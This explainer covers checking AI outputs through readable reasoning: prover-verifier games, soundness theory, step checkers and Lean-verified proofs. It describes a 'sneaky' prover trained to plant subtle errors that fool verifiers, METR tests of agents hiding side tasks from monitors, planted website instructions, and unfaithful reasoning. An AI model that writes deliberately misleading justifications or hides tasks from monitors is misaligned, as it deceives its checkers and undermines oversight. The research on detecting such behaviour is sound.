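# Using readable model reasoning to check AI outputs, from low-stakes answers to high-stakes code

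## Legible reasoning, its checkers and the idea of stakes

In artificial intelligence, legible reasoning is reasoning that a language model writes out in a form someone else can follow and check. When asked an arithmetic question, for example, a model can reply with just a number or write out its working first. This step-by-step text, written while working towards an answer, is called a chain of thought. Since it is mostly in ordinary language, a person or a second model can read it and decide whether to accept the answer. People still disagree about how far this check can be relied on and for which outputs it is enough.

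Chains of thought began as a way to improve a model's answers by prompting it to think out loud. Developers now train reasoning models, which include the flagships of the large AI companies, to write at length before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many of the leading companies and safety institutes, explains that this training rewards the final answer and does not directly reward the reasoning. The training changes the reasoning only as far as that helps the model reach a rewarded answer, so it does little to make the reasoning easy to read.

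Models still depend on the text for some of their reasoning. Nearly all current models are Transformers, networks in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result computed late in the stack can reach the early layers again only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues caution that although hard problems require a model to write out some of its reasoning, other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad than as the model's account of its own reasoning.

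### The age problem

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a short school math problem. Aliya is 3. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45.

A model that OpenAI's researchers were training to mislead gave a wrong version close to this one. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15. Her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 5 × 15 = 75. An earlier round of the same training produced a cruder mistake, with a final answer of 36.

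| Version | Shawna's age | Father's age |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 |
| Fluent error | 3 × 5 = 15 | 5 × 15 = 75 |
| Arithmetic slip | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 9 = 36 |

A checker can find the slip with a pocket calculator, but not the fluent error, because both multiplications in that version are right. Its sentences also follow one another, and the numbers 3 and 5 both come from the question. The mistake is the step 3 × 5, which multiplies Aliya's age by a number that describes the relation between Shawna and her father. A checker who tests only the arithmetic will accept 75. To catch the error, the checker has to go back to the question and check what the 5 refers to.

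### Readable, correct, faithful

People often confuse three questions: whether the reasoning is readable, whether the answer is correct, and whether the reasoning shows what produced the answer. A "yes" to one doesn't answer the other two.

Researchers disagree about what readability means, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's age problem, counts an explanation as legible only if a reader understands it so fully that any error would show. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) asks for less. Its scale runs from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), and the paper states that the scale does not measure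 whether the reasoning is any good. The 75 version would presumably score a 4 on that scale, but by Kirchner's definition it is legible only to a reader who would notice the stray 5. Here, legibility means both how easily a reader can follow a justification and how easily the reader can spot any error in it. When a training run went wrong, Kirchner and colleagues got a plainly illegible answer to the same age problem. It rambles about "useful notations", turns the ages into dollars, sets 3 × 5 equal to 190 and arrives at 385.

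Correctness is whether the answer is right. The 75 version is readable but wrong. Solutions can also be right but unreadable. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible but still reached the right number. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in law. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and law students rated its reasoning. Giving the model an expert's step-by-step method raised the thoroughness rating from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but agreement with the court's actual rulings fell from 82% to 77%, the same as always guessing that the state had lost. The predictions clearly did not improve, but the drop amounts to one case in a sample of 22, which is too little to conclude that better reasoning hurts.

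Faithfulness is whether a justification accurately describes what led the model to its output. In early trials, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised well-known cases, so they switched to recent ones. A model that remembers the outcome of a famous case can still write several clear paragraphs weighing the facts before giving the correct ruling, even though it recalled the ruling from memory. Emmons and colleagues say that on easy tasks, too, the written reasoning may be a rationalisation with no bearing on the computation. They add that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning.

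Faithfulness matters little for the age problem, because two multiplications, each traceable to the question, establish 45 whatever went on inside the model. Kirchner and colleagues similarly say that legibility lets a reader verify a solution while ignoring how the model reached it. Faithfulness begins to matter when the reader cannot verify the answer from the text alone. For example, a model might recommend one supplier over another and give sensible reasons. The recommendation does not follow from those reasons as 45 follows from the multiplications, so the reader would like to know whether something else decided it, such as an instruction planted on the supplier's website.

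### What the reader gets to see

A justification is any reasoning shown to a reader in support of an output. It can be the raw chain of thought, a summary of it (usually much shorter), or an explanation that the model writes afterwards as part of its answer. For the age problem, the raw chain of thought might include a false start ("15? no, that uses the father's 5"), while the summary might report only that the model worked out Shawna's age and then her father's. The explanation would give only the two lines of working that end at 45.

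Kirchner and colleagues cite a court's written opinion, which sets out support for its ruling, as an example of legible justification. Raina and colleagues compare a model's hidden working to the court's unpublished deliberations. An opinion can be sound, and a lawyer can check it for errors, even if it doesn't record what the judges said to each other. Kirchner and colleagues did not separate justification from working in their experiments, since the solution that reviewers read was also the model's working. They list this as a limitation and suggest that a second model could turn rough working into a readable proof.

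Outsiders who use the best-known commercial systems do not get the raw reasoning. OpenAI withholds it from developers who build on its models and supplies a summary only on request. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, which on most of Anthropic's recent models is blank unless the developer turns it on. Google's developer interface also returns only summaries, according to *Gemini thinking*. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, whether or not it is shown. OpenAI gives safety as its reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anthropic cites preventing misuse, although it had earlier made the thought process of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible.

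Some other models show their raw reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as doing so in March 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, also produce it.

An outsider who sees only a summary can check whether it is coherent and supports the answer, but cannot tell whether it omits a mistake or doubt that was in the original reasoning. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, and a customer has to take that on trust.

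The loss has affected research. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini out of their comparison because summaries are a different kind of object from the reasoning itself. Raina and colleagues had planned around the same obstacle, but found that the summaries were often empty as well as compressed. GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, yet its summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under their three prompts. This left them nothing reliable to score, so they graded the explanation in the answer instead.

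METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents carried out a hidden side task during an ordinary one while a second model tried to catch them. Reading GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller, and METR suggests this may be partly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of summarising, but it is a reason not to assume that a summary is as good as the original.

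### Who checks, and at what price

A checker is a person or system that judges an output from its justification. People are the obvious choice, but they are expensive. Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 reviewers to check school arithmetic, gave them 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. If each judgement took the full 45 seconds, that is about 200 hours of paid work.

Harder problems produce longer chains of thought. Across competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles, Roytburg and colleagues found that average chain-of-thought length ranged from 686 tokens for one small model to 5,716 for the model with the longest. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, reading them once would take about 2 minutes for the shortest average and 17 minutes for the longest, and checking anything would take more time. OpenAI warns developers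 that its models may use tens of thousands of tokens on a single problem.

A smaller model reads the same text much faster and for much less money. In Kirchner's main experiments, the checking model had about a thousandth of the solving model's computing power behind it. AI companies sell smaller models alongside their flagships. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work and GPT-6 Luna where cost and speed matter most. These models are priced per token, so a longer justification costs more to check, and the cost rises further if the checker writes out its own reasoning.

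Saving money is only one reason to use small checkers. Kirchner and colleagues also use the small model as a stand-in for a human checking a more capable system. If models surpass people in a field, every human checker there will be in that position, and experiments with weak models give some idea of what to expect.

A model is an imperfect stand-in for a human checker. A model too weak to solve a problem may also be too weak to spot the errors in a solution, and even strong models do not judge as people do. When Raina and colleagues had three top-tier models rate the same legal reasoning that the law students had rated, the models' ratings were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students'. Both human and model checkers can also show over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Experiments can test whether a readable justification protects human readers from over-reliance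 or makes it worse.

From here on, "human review" means inspection by a person with the authority to reject an output before it takes effect. Reading the reasoning behind a program change after the change has gone live doesn't count, though the reader may learn a great deal from it.

### Low stakes and high stakes

How much checking an output needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues remark that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings, but they do not say where high stakes begin. Here, an output is high-stakes if one error can cause serious or irreversible harm, and low-stakes if an error does little harm and can be undone. Modest harm counts as serious if it affects enough people at once.

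If a draft email proposes a meeting on the wrong day, the sender may notice before sending it. Otherwise the recipient writes back, and each of them has lost a minute. If a change to payment software makes it charge some customers twice, the program keeps making the error until somebody notices, which may be thousands of purchases later. The company can refund the money, but it cannot as easily undo the harm to a customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime.

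Stakes depend on how much damage an error would do, not on how likely the error is. A change to payment software is therefore high-stakes even if it is almost certainly right. Checking a justification can make an error less likely to get through, but it doesn't reduce the damage from one that does.

The stakes also don't depend on the kind of text. The same draft email carries higher stakes if a program sends it to 50,000 customers without anyone checking it, because nobody can call it back. Much generated code is harmless. A script that renames someone's holiday photographs is low-stakes if there is a backup, but without one, a mistake in a single line can overwrite the only copies.

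## What theory says a checker can guarantee

A checker saves work only if checking an answer is easier than finding it, and for some problems it is much easier. For example, no computer today can find the two prime factors of a large enough number, but anyone given the factors can confirm them with one multiplication.

Random tests make more answers quick to check. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, and reports the product C. Recomputing C by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones, compute A(Br) and Cr, and see whether they match, which takes about three million. The results always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere, so repeating the test with ten independent random columns leaves less than a 1 in 1,000 chance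 of missing an error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use this test, known as Freivalds' check, in a theory of how people can check a model's claims.

The test works even if whoever supplied C is trying to cheat. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, offer the same protection for a much wider range of claims. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions, which are often random. In a good protocol, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and even a dishonest prover has little chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness).

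### Completeness and soundness for language models

Kirchner and colleagues adapt these two properties to language models. Their prover π is a strong model that writes a solution z to a problem x. Their verifier v is a weaker model that gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. The definitions are then:

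- **Completeness:** for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1. The prover always gets the answer right, and the verifier always gives it full marks.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in a family H and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. No prover in the family can get any credit for a wrong answer.

The family H consists of models with the same size, architecture and training method as the model being checked. A verifier that is sound against small models might still accept wrong answers from a larger one.

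These definitions cover only whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is valid. In the age problem, a solution could calculate Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 3 = 45. Both steps misuse the information in the question, but 45 is the right answer, so a sound verifier can still accept the solution.

### The equilibrium theorem

Kirchner and colleagues then describe a game that links the two properties to incentives. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, h, it should give correct solutions, and in the sneaky role, s, it should give incorrect ones. The verifier sees an equal mix of both and loses points whenever its score differs from correct(x, z). The prover's reward is r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it does not. The reward must satisfy two conditions:

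- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

The verifier moves first. It commits to a way of scoring, and the prover replies with whatever solutions pay best under it. The verifier therefore has to choose a rule that will hold up against the prover's best reply. If neither player can then gain by changing strategy, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after an economist who studied markets with a leader and a follower. Theorem 1 is:

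Some s makes (v, h, s) a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium ⇔ completeness and soundness hold for v and h.

To see why, suppose the verifier scores the wrong answer 75 at 0.3 and every other wrong answer at 0. The sneaky prover will switch to 75 and the verifier will lose points, so this cannot be an equilibrium, and at equilibrium every wrong solution must score 0. The helpful prover would likewise swap any wrong answer for a right one, and the verifier has to give that answer full marks to avoid losing points. Conversely, if both properties hold, the verifier loses nothing, the helpful prover gets the highest possible reward, and the sneaky prover has only solutions that score 0. None of them can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

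Real models do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Kirchner and colleagues let the prover be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, but a language model samples its words at random and can represent only some of those functions. It may therefore never find the correct solution, or a wrong one that would expose a weakness in the verifier. Even where an equilibrium exists, nobody can guarantee that training neural networks will reach it. In their experiments, they settle for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong solutions from a limited range of attacks.

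The theorem also assumes that the correct answers are known. This holds during training on school arithmetic, which comes with an answer key. In practice, people need a verifier for new problems whose answers they don't know, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will work on those.

A less obvious assumption is that the verifier can avoid losing any points. Kim and Lee (2026) prove a similar theorem in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* and explicitly assume that some available verifier can perfectly distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. A small model may not be able to do this. The theorem describes a successful outcome but gives no reason to think that a weak verifier can achieve it.

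### Separating correct from checkable

Kim and Lee object that Kirchner's completeness mixes up being right with being checkable. A prover that gets a single problem wrong fails the definition, even if all its correct solutions are easy to check and the verifier catches the wrong one. Their version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution when it is correct (if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1). Their soundness condition covers every possible solution, whoever wrote it. They treat whether the prover is always right as a separate property, which they call correctness.

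Kim and Lee also split the prover in two. A solver, trained only to get answers right, writes a solution and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check and has to keep the solver's final answer. They call this requirement faithfulness, but their use of the word is narrower than usual because only the two answers have to match. The translator could reach the solver's answer by a completely different route.

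Kim and Lee's game separates the solver, which produces an answer, from the translator, which argues for that answer to a verifier. The separation is meant to avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to be easy to check as well as correct. A second, sneaky translator sees the right answer and argues for a wrong one. Kim and Lee prove that the game is at equilibrium exactly when the ordinary translator is faithful to the solver and completeness and soundness both hold. Suppose the right answer is 45. If the solver answers 45, the translator must produce an argument that the verifier accepts. If the solver answers 75, the translator must still argue for 75, and the verifier rejects the argument but doesn't correct the answer.

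### What acceptance is worth

No real checker is perfect, so the chance that an accepted answer is right depends on how often the model is right, how often the checker accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right, and the checker accepts 95% of the correct answers.

| | Checker accepts 20% of incorrect answers | Checker accepts 60% of incorrect answers |
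|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 40 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 95% | 86% |

Accepting everything would give 80%, so the more lenient checker adds only about six percentage points.

The 95% in the bottom row depends on the model as well as the checker. It falls to 83% if the stricter checker is given answers from a model that is right only half the time. The checker's error rates can also change with the kind of mistake. It might reject nearly every slip like 5 × 9 = 36 but accept most fluent errors like Shawna's 3 × 5. Acceptance means the same thing regardless of who wrote the answer only if the checker is perfectly sound.

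### Learning to check each step

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) works out how many mistakes a checker will make while it learns. The checker goes through a solution and decides whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. An expert then reveals where the first error was, if there was one. Accepting a bad step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a good one is a completeness mistake. The solutions can come in any order, even one that an adversary chooses, which matters because a model may change what it writes in response to the checker.

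Balcan and colleagues assume that correctness is local, meaning that each step can be judged from the problem and the earlier steps alone. They also assume that the checker starts with a set H of candidate rules for judging steps, one of which always agrees with the expert. The age problem fits these assumptions well, as long as H includes rules that check more than the arithmetic. Other justifications hardly fit them. For example, every step in a case for choosing a supplier can be true and relevant, and the case can still mislead because it leaves out the firm's record of late deliveries.

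Suppose a checker must learn which of 1,024 rules in a set H correctly identifies good steps. If it goes with the majority of the remaining rules, it makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If it must never accept a bad step, it can accept a step only when all the remaining rules classify it as good. Each wrong rejection may then eliminate just one rule, so in the worst case it rejects good steps 1,023 times. In general, the majority method makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, and a checker that never accepts a bad step makes at most |H| − 1.

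In the worst case that Balcan and colleagues construct, exactly one chain of reasoning is bad, and each rule in H points to a different one. A perfectly sound checker has to reject each chain that might be the bad one until the expert clears it. If the checker may make one soundness mistake, it can accept every chain until it wrongly accepts the bad one, which reveals the correct rule. That one mistake replaces 1,023 wrong rejections. Other problems are easier. In river-crossing puzzles, a checker that accepts only moves already approved in the puzzle or by the expert stays perfectly sound and still learns quickly.

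A step checker can also help a model write correct solutions. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step solution correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect checker, it can retry each step until it is right, which takes about 20 single-step attempts on average. With a learned checker, the combined system returns either a full solution or "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove a limit on its rate of wrong solutions that depends only on the checker's soundness mistakes and is zero if the checker never makes any. Rejecting good steps leads to more retries and more answers of "I don't know".

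For this to work, the checker has to train on the consequences of its own mistakes. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that starts proposing one particular bad step after a checker wrongly rejects a good one. A checker trained only on a perfect expert's sessions will never see this behavior, because the expert never rejects a good step.

### Checks that a person can carry out

Zhang and colleagues ask when a person can accept a model's conclusion without seeing inside the model, even if that person could not have produced the model's argument and may not be able to follow all of it. They call this verifiability without transparency. In their main example, the model's conclusion is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel, then picks one at random and compares it with the records. If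 there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a properly performed check finds one with probability at least 1/J, whatever argument the model produces.

People make mistakes, so the theory assumes that the organiser performs each check properly with probability at least c. It also assumes that an honest model supplies what the check needs with probability at least a. If a properly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, a check that may be performed badly passes it with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The organiser rejects the claim at the first failed check. After each pass, the organiser multiplies together these upper limits for all the checks so far, and accepts the claim once the product is at or below a chosen limit δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts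 its answers. If acceptance takes K passed checks, the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)^K.

Extra checks therefore help catch false claims but also give true ones more chances to fail by accident. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs more than 300 random checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

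Freivalds' check is much more efficient, because each round exposes an error at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five rounds would limit false acceptance to 3.3%, while multiplying out the matrices once would leave it at 6.2%, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in the longer calculation. Their figures for human reliability are illustrative, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured them yet. An average success rate from an experiment would not be enough to establish c, because c has to hold even against a model that words true answers to make them hard to check.

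The guarantee also holds only if the claim is definitely true or false and the check has a known chance of catching a false claim. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements, creative work and claims about how a program behaves on every input. Finding a chain of thought convincing doesn't count as a check in this sense, because nobody knows in advance how often a false claim would pass.

### Proof without a readable text

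Mathematicians already have checkers that are almost perfectly sound. A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof, written in a formal language, against the basic rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls Lean the most popular one among mathematicians. He also reports that people took about 20 work-years to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, while in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

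On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code ran to 17 million lines. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months.

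The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, and using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

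Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports successful checks of his own, including one of a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original. He is also writing an account that people can read, but his 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not itself prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before the readable explanation was finished, because a sound enough checker can establish that a proof is correct even if people can't read it.

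A proof assistant establishes only that a proof proves the formal statement, so people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, includes a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the statement, but they could miss a mistake that made the statement easier to prove. Formal proofs about software have the same problem, since someone has to write down what the program should do. It may not be possible to write a formal statement for a supplier recommendation.

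Sometimes the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. According to Xena, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results.

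The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of it, experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that version. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has also proved in Lean, is a harder case. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. In mid-November, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Someone has to read those definitions to know what the proof establishes, even if nobody reads the proof.

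## Experiments that train strong models to be checkable by weak ones

Completeness and soundness describe what a good prover and verifier achieve together, but not how to train them. Kirchner and colleagues devised a training method and tried it on school arithmetic. Earlier prover-verifier games had mostly involved yes-or-no questions, whereas in this one the prover had to find a number and write out a solution that led to it.

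The researchers first tried the usual approach of rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but it began solving each question in several different ways within one solution. The solutions grew until, after about 8,000 training steps, they hit the length limit and accuracy dropped sharply. People had trouble judging the solutions even before that point.

### The training game

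The problems were grade-school word problems from the public GSM collection, each with one numerical answer, plus 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT generated. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover on half the problems and the verifier on the other half. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had learned from some human-written derivations.

One prover plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prompt contains instructions to explain every step in detail. The sneaky prompt adds a "dishonest mode", with instructions to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out. The stated pretext is that the flaw will help a student learn.

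Each round starts with the verifier. It reads correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem x and gives each a score V, which can be any number. Training pushes the score of the correct solution, z⁺, above the score of the incorrect one, z⁻, by minimising this loss:

−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one, the loss is about 0.13. If the two tie, it is 0.69, and if the incorrect solution scores 2 points higher, it is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score for a problem would not change it. A small extra penalty on the square of each score keeps the scores near zero.

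Then the prover trains by reinforcement learning: it writes many solutions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward depends on how far a solution's score lies above or below the average for the prover's attempts at that problem in that role. An above-average solution earns that difference if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it does not. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the age problem, and the verifier gives them these scores:

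| Solution | Score | Compared with average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear working, 45 | 3 | +2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Fluent error, 75 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rambling working, 45 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Arithmetic slip, 36 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover loses only 0.5 for the fluent error but 1 for the correct, rambling solution. This violates the equilibrium theorem's first condition, that fitting the role always earns more reward. Kirchner and colleagues did this deliberately to prioritize being convincing over fitting the role, and found that training went better.

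The verifier then trains on the prover's new solutions as well as the earlier ones, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next. Both models restart each round from their original weights, so only the solutions carry over. In the run that supplied the solutions for the main human test, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Reaching that point took longer in later rounds.

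The errors also became subtler. Early in round 1, one wrong solution to a problem about a lemonade stand included speculation about the meaning of the word "lemonade". By round 3, a solution to a problem about painting a flat added up the floor areas correctly but then divided 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The later steps followed correctly from that error, so the flatmates needed four gallons instead of three and each paid $100 instead of $75.

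A verifier that catches the prover it trained with may still be fooled by a new one. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool the finished verifiers, using three kinds of reward. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Against verifiers with a thousandth, the ratio used in the main run, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. The verifiers clearly became harder to fool, but soundness requires a verifier to resist every prover, and the experiment tested only three kinds of attack.

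### Why the reward and the verifier's size matter

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the one in the theorem. It gave the verifier's score when a solution's correctness matched the prover's role, and −2 when it didn't. Training went worse, and they suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions diverged in style too early. A verifier can then use style to separate right from wrong and never learn to find errors.

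To measure the drift, they trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. Under the reward closer to the theorem, the model could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the reward in the table, it could tell them apart in the early rounds but did little better than chance by the last. The verifier learned from the sneaky prover's errors only once that prover closely imitated good solutions.

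Training went about the same with verifiers that had anywhere from 1/1,000 to about 1/60 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, it became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. The rambling answer of 385 to the age problem came from such a run. A verifier that small may be unable to tell good reasoning from bad, in which case training rewards the prover for whatever the verifier happens to score highly, even if the reasoning is bad.

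Training with a verifier the same size as the prover failed in another way. The provers were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. A strong verifier can also follow or redo muddled working, which may put little pressure on the prover to write clearly.

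The verifier's size may not have caused either failure, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the 1/1,000 verifier. They say better settings might make the others work.

### The test on people

The prover's training used no human judgements, so the main question was whether people could also check solutions written for a small model. The 75 reviewers judged solutions from the starting model, from two stages of the correctness-only training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each, so guessing would have scored 50%. They had 45 seconds per solution, could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and did not learn whether their judgements were right. Kirchner and colleagues limited each person to four hours and excluded four reviewers who did no better than chance.

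Reviewers reliably distinguished the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions, and they also took longer. Their performance declined most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checks are most needed. With checkability training, reviewers became faster and more accurate each round, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's. The paper plots these accuracies and times but does not give their values, so "nearly twice" is the best available guide to the size of the effect.

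Part of that effect may come from the scoring. Kirchner and colleagues classified solutions as correct or incorrect by their final answers but told reviewers to judge the whole solution. A reviewer who followed those instructions and rejected a garbled derivation with the right final number was presumably marked wrong. Training only for correctness produced many such derivations. They are still hard to use, but rejecting them is a different failure from accepting a wrong answer.

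The test also left out about a third of the problems in each round because the model's sampled solutions to them were either all correct or all wrong. More importantly, none of the wrong solutions in the test came from the sneaky prover, so they were honest mistakes.

The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with 10 reviewers and a one-minute limit. Their accuracy fell over the rounds, which suggests that errors written to fool a small model also fool people. But the reviewers saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Of the two, only fatigue could explain the fall, since practice would have raised accuracy.

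The pilot also included solutions from provers that had no roles and simply maximised the verifier's score. Over three rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, but human accuracy on these solutions did not change significantly. Making a verifier harder to fool is therefore not enough to show that people will find the solutions easier to check, although the pilot is too weak to be conclusive.

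### The legibility tax

The helpful prover ended up about as legible as the starting model and much more accurate, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, its accuracy gain was half that of the correctness-only model. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model, which implies a starting accuracy near 40% and a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points.

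Kirchner and colleagues think this comparison may overstate the legibility tax. Stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given them a less accurate but more legible model to compare with, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. Accuracy may also have suffered because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its justification. A model may need to try several approaches to a hard problem, while a reader wants to see only the one that worked.

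More recent models show a similar but less consistent tension. Roytburg and colleagues cut off the reasoning of 12 open models at various points and recorded how often a much smaller model could finish the problem from there. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less (a rank correlation of −0.39). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for helping the small models. However, Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate at 70%, ranked first. These models differ in much more than accuracy, so the correlation can't show that training for correctness made their reasoning less useful.

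Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, used a similar measure as a reward. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They cut off its reasoning at a random point, gave the first part to a 3-billion-parameter model, and rewarded the larger model if the smaller one reached the right answer. They also kept a reward for the larger model's own answers.

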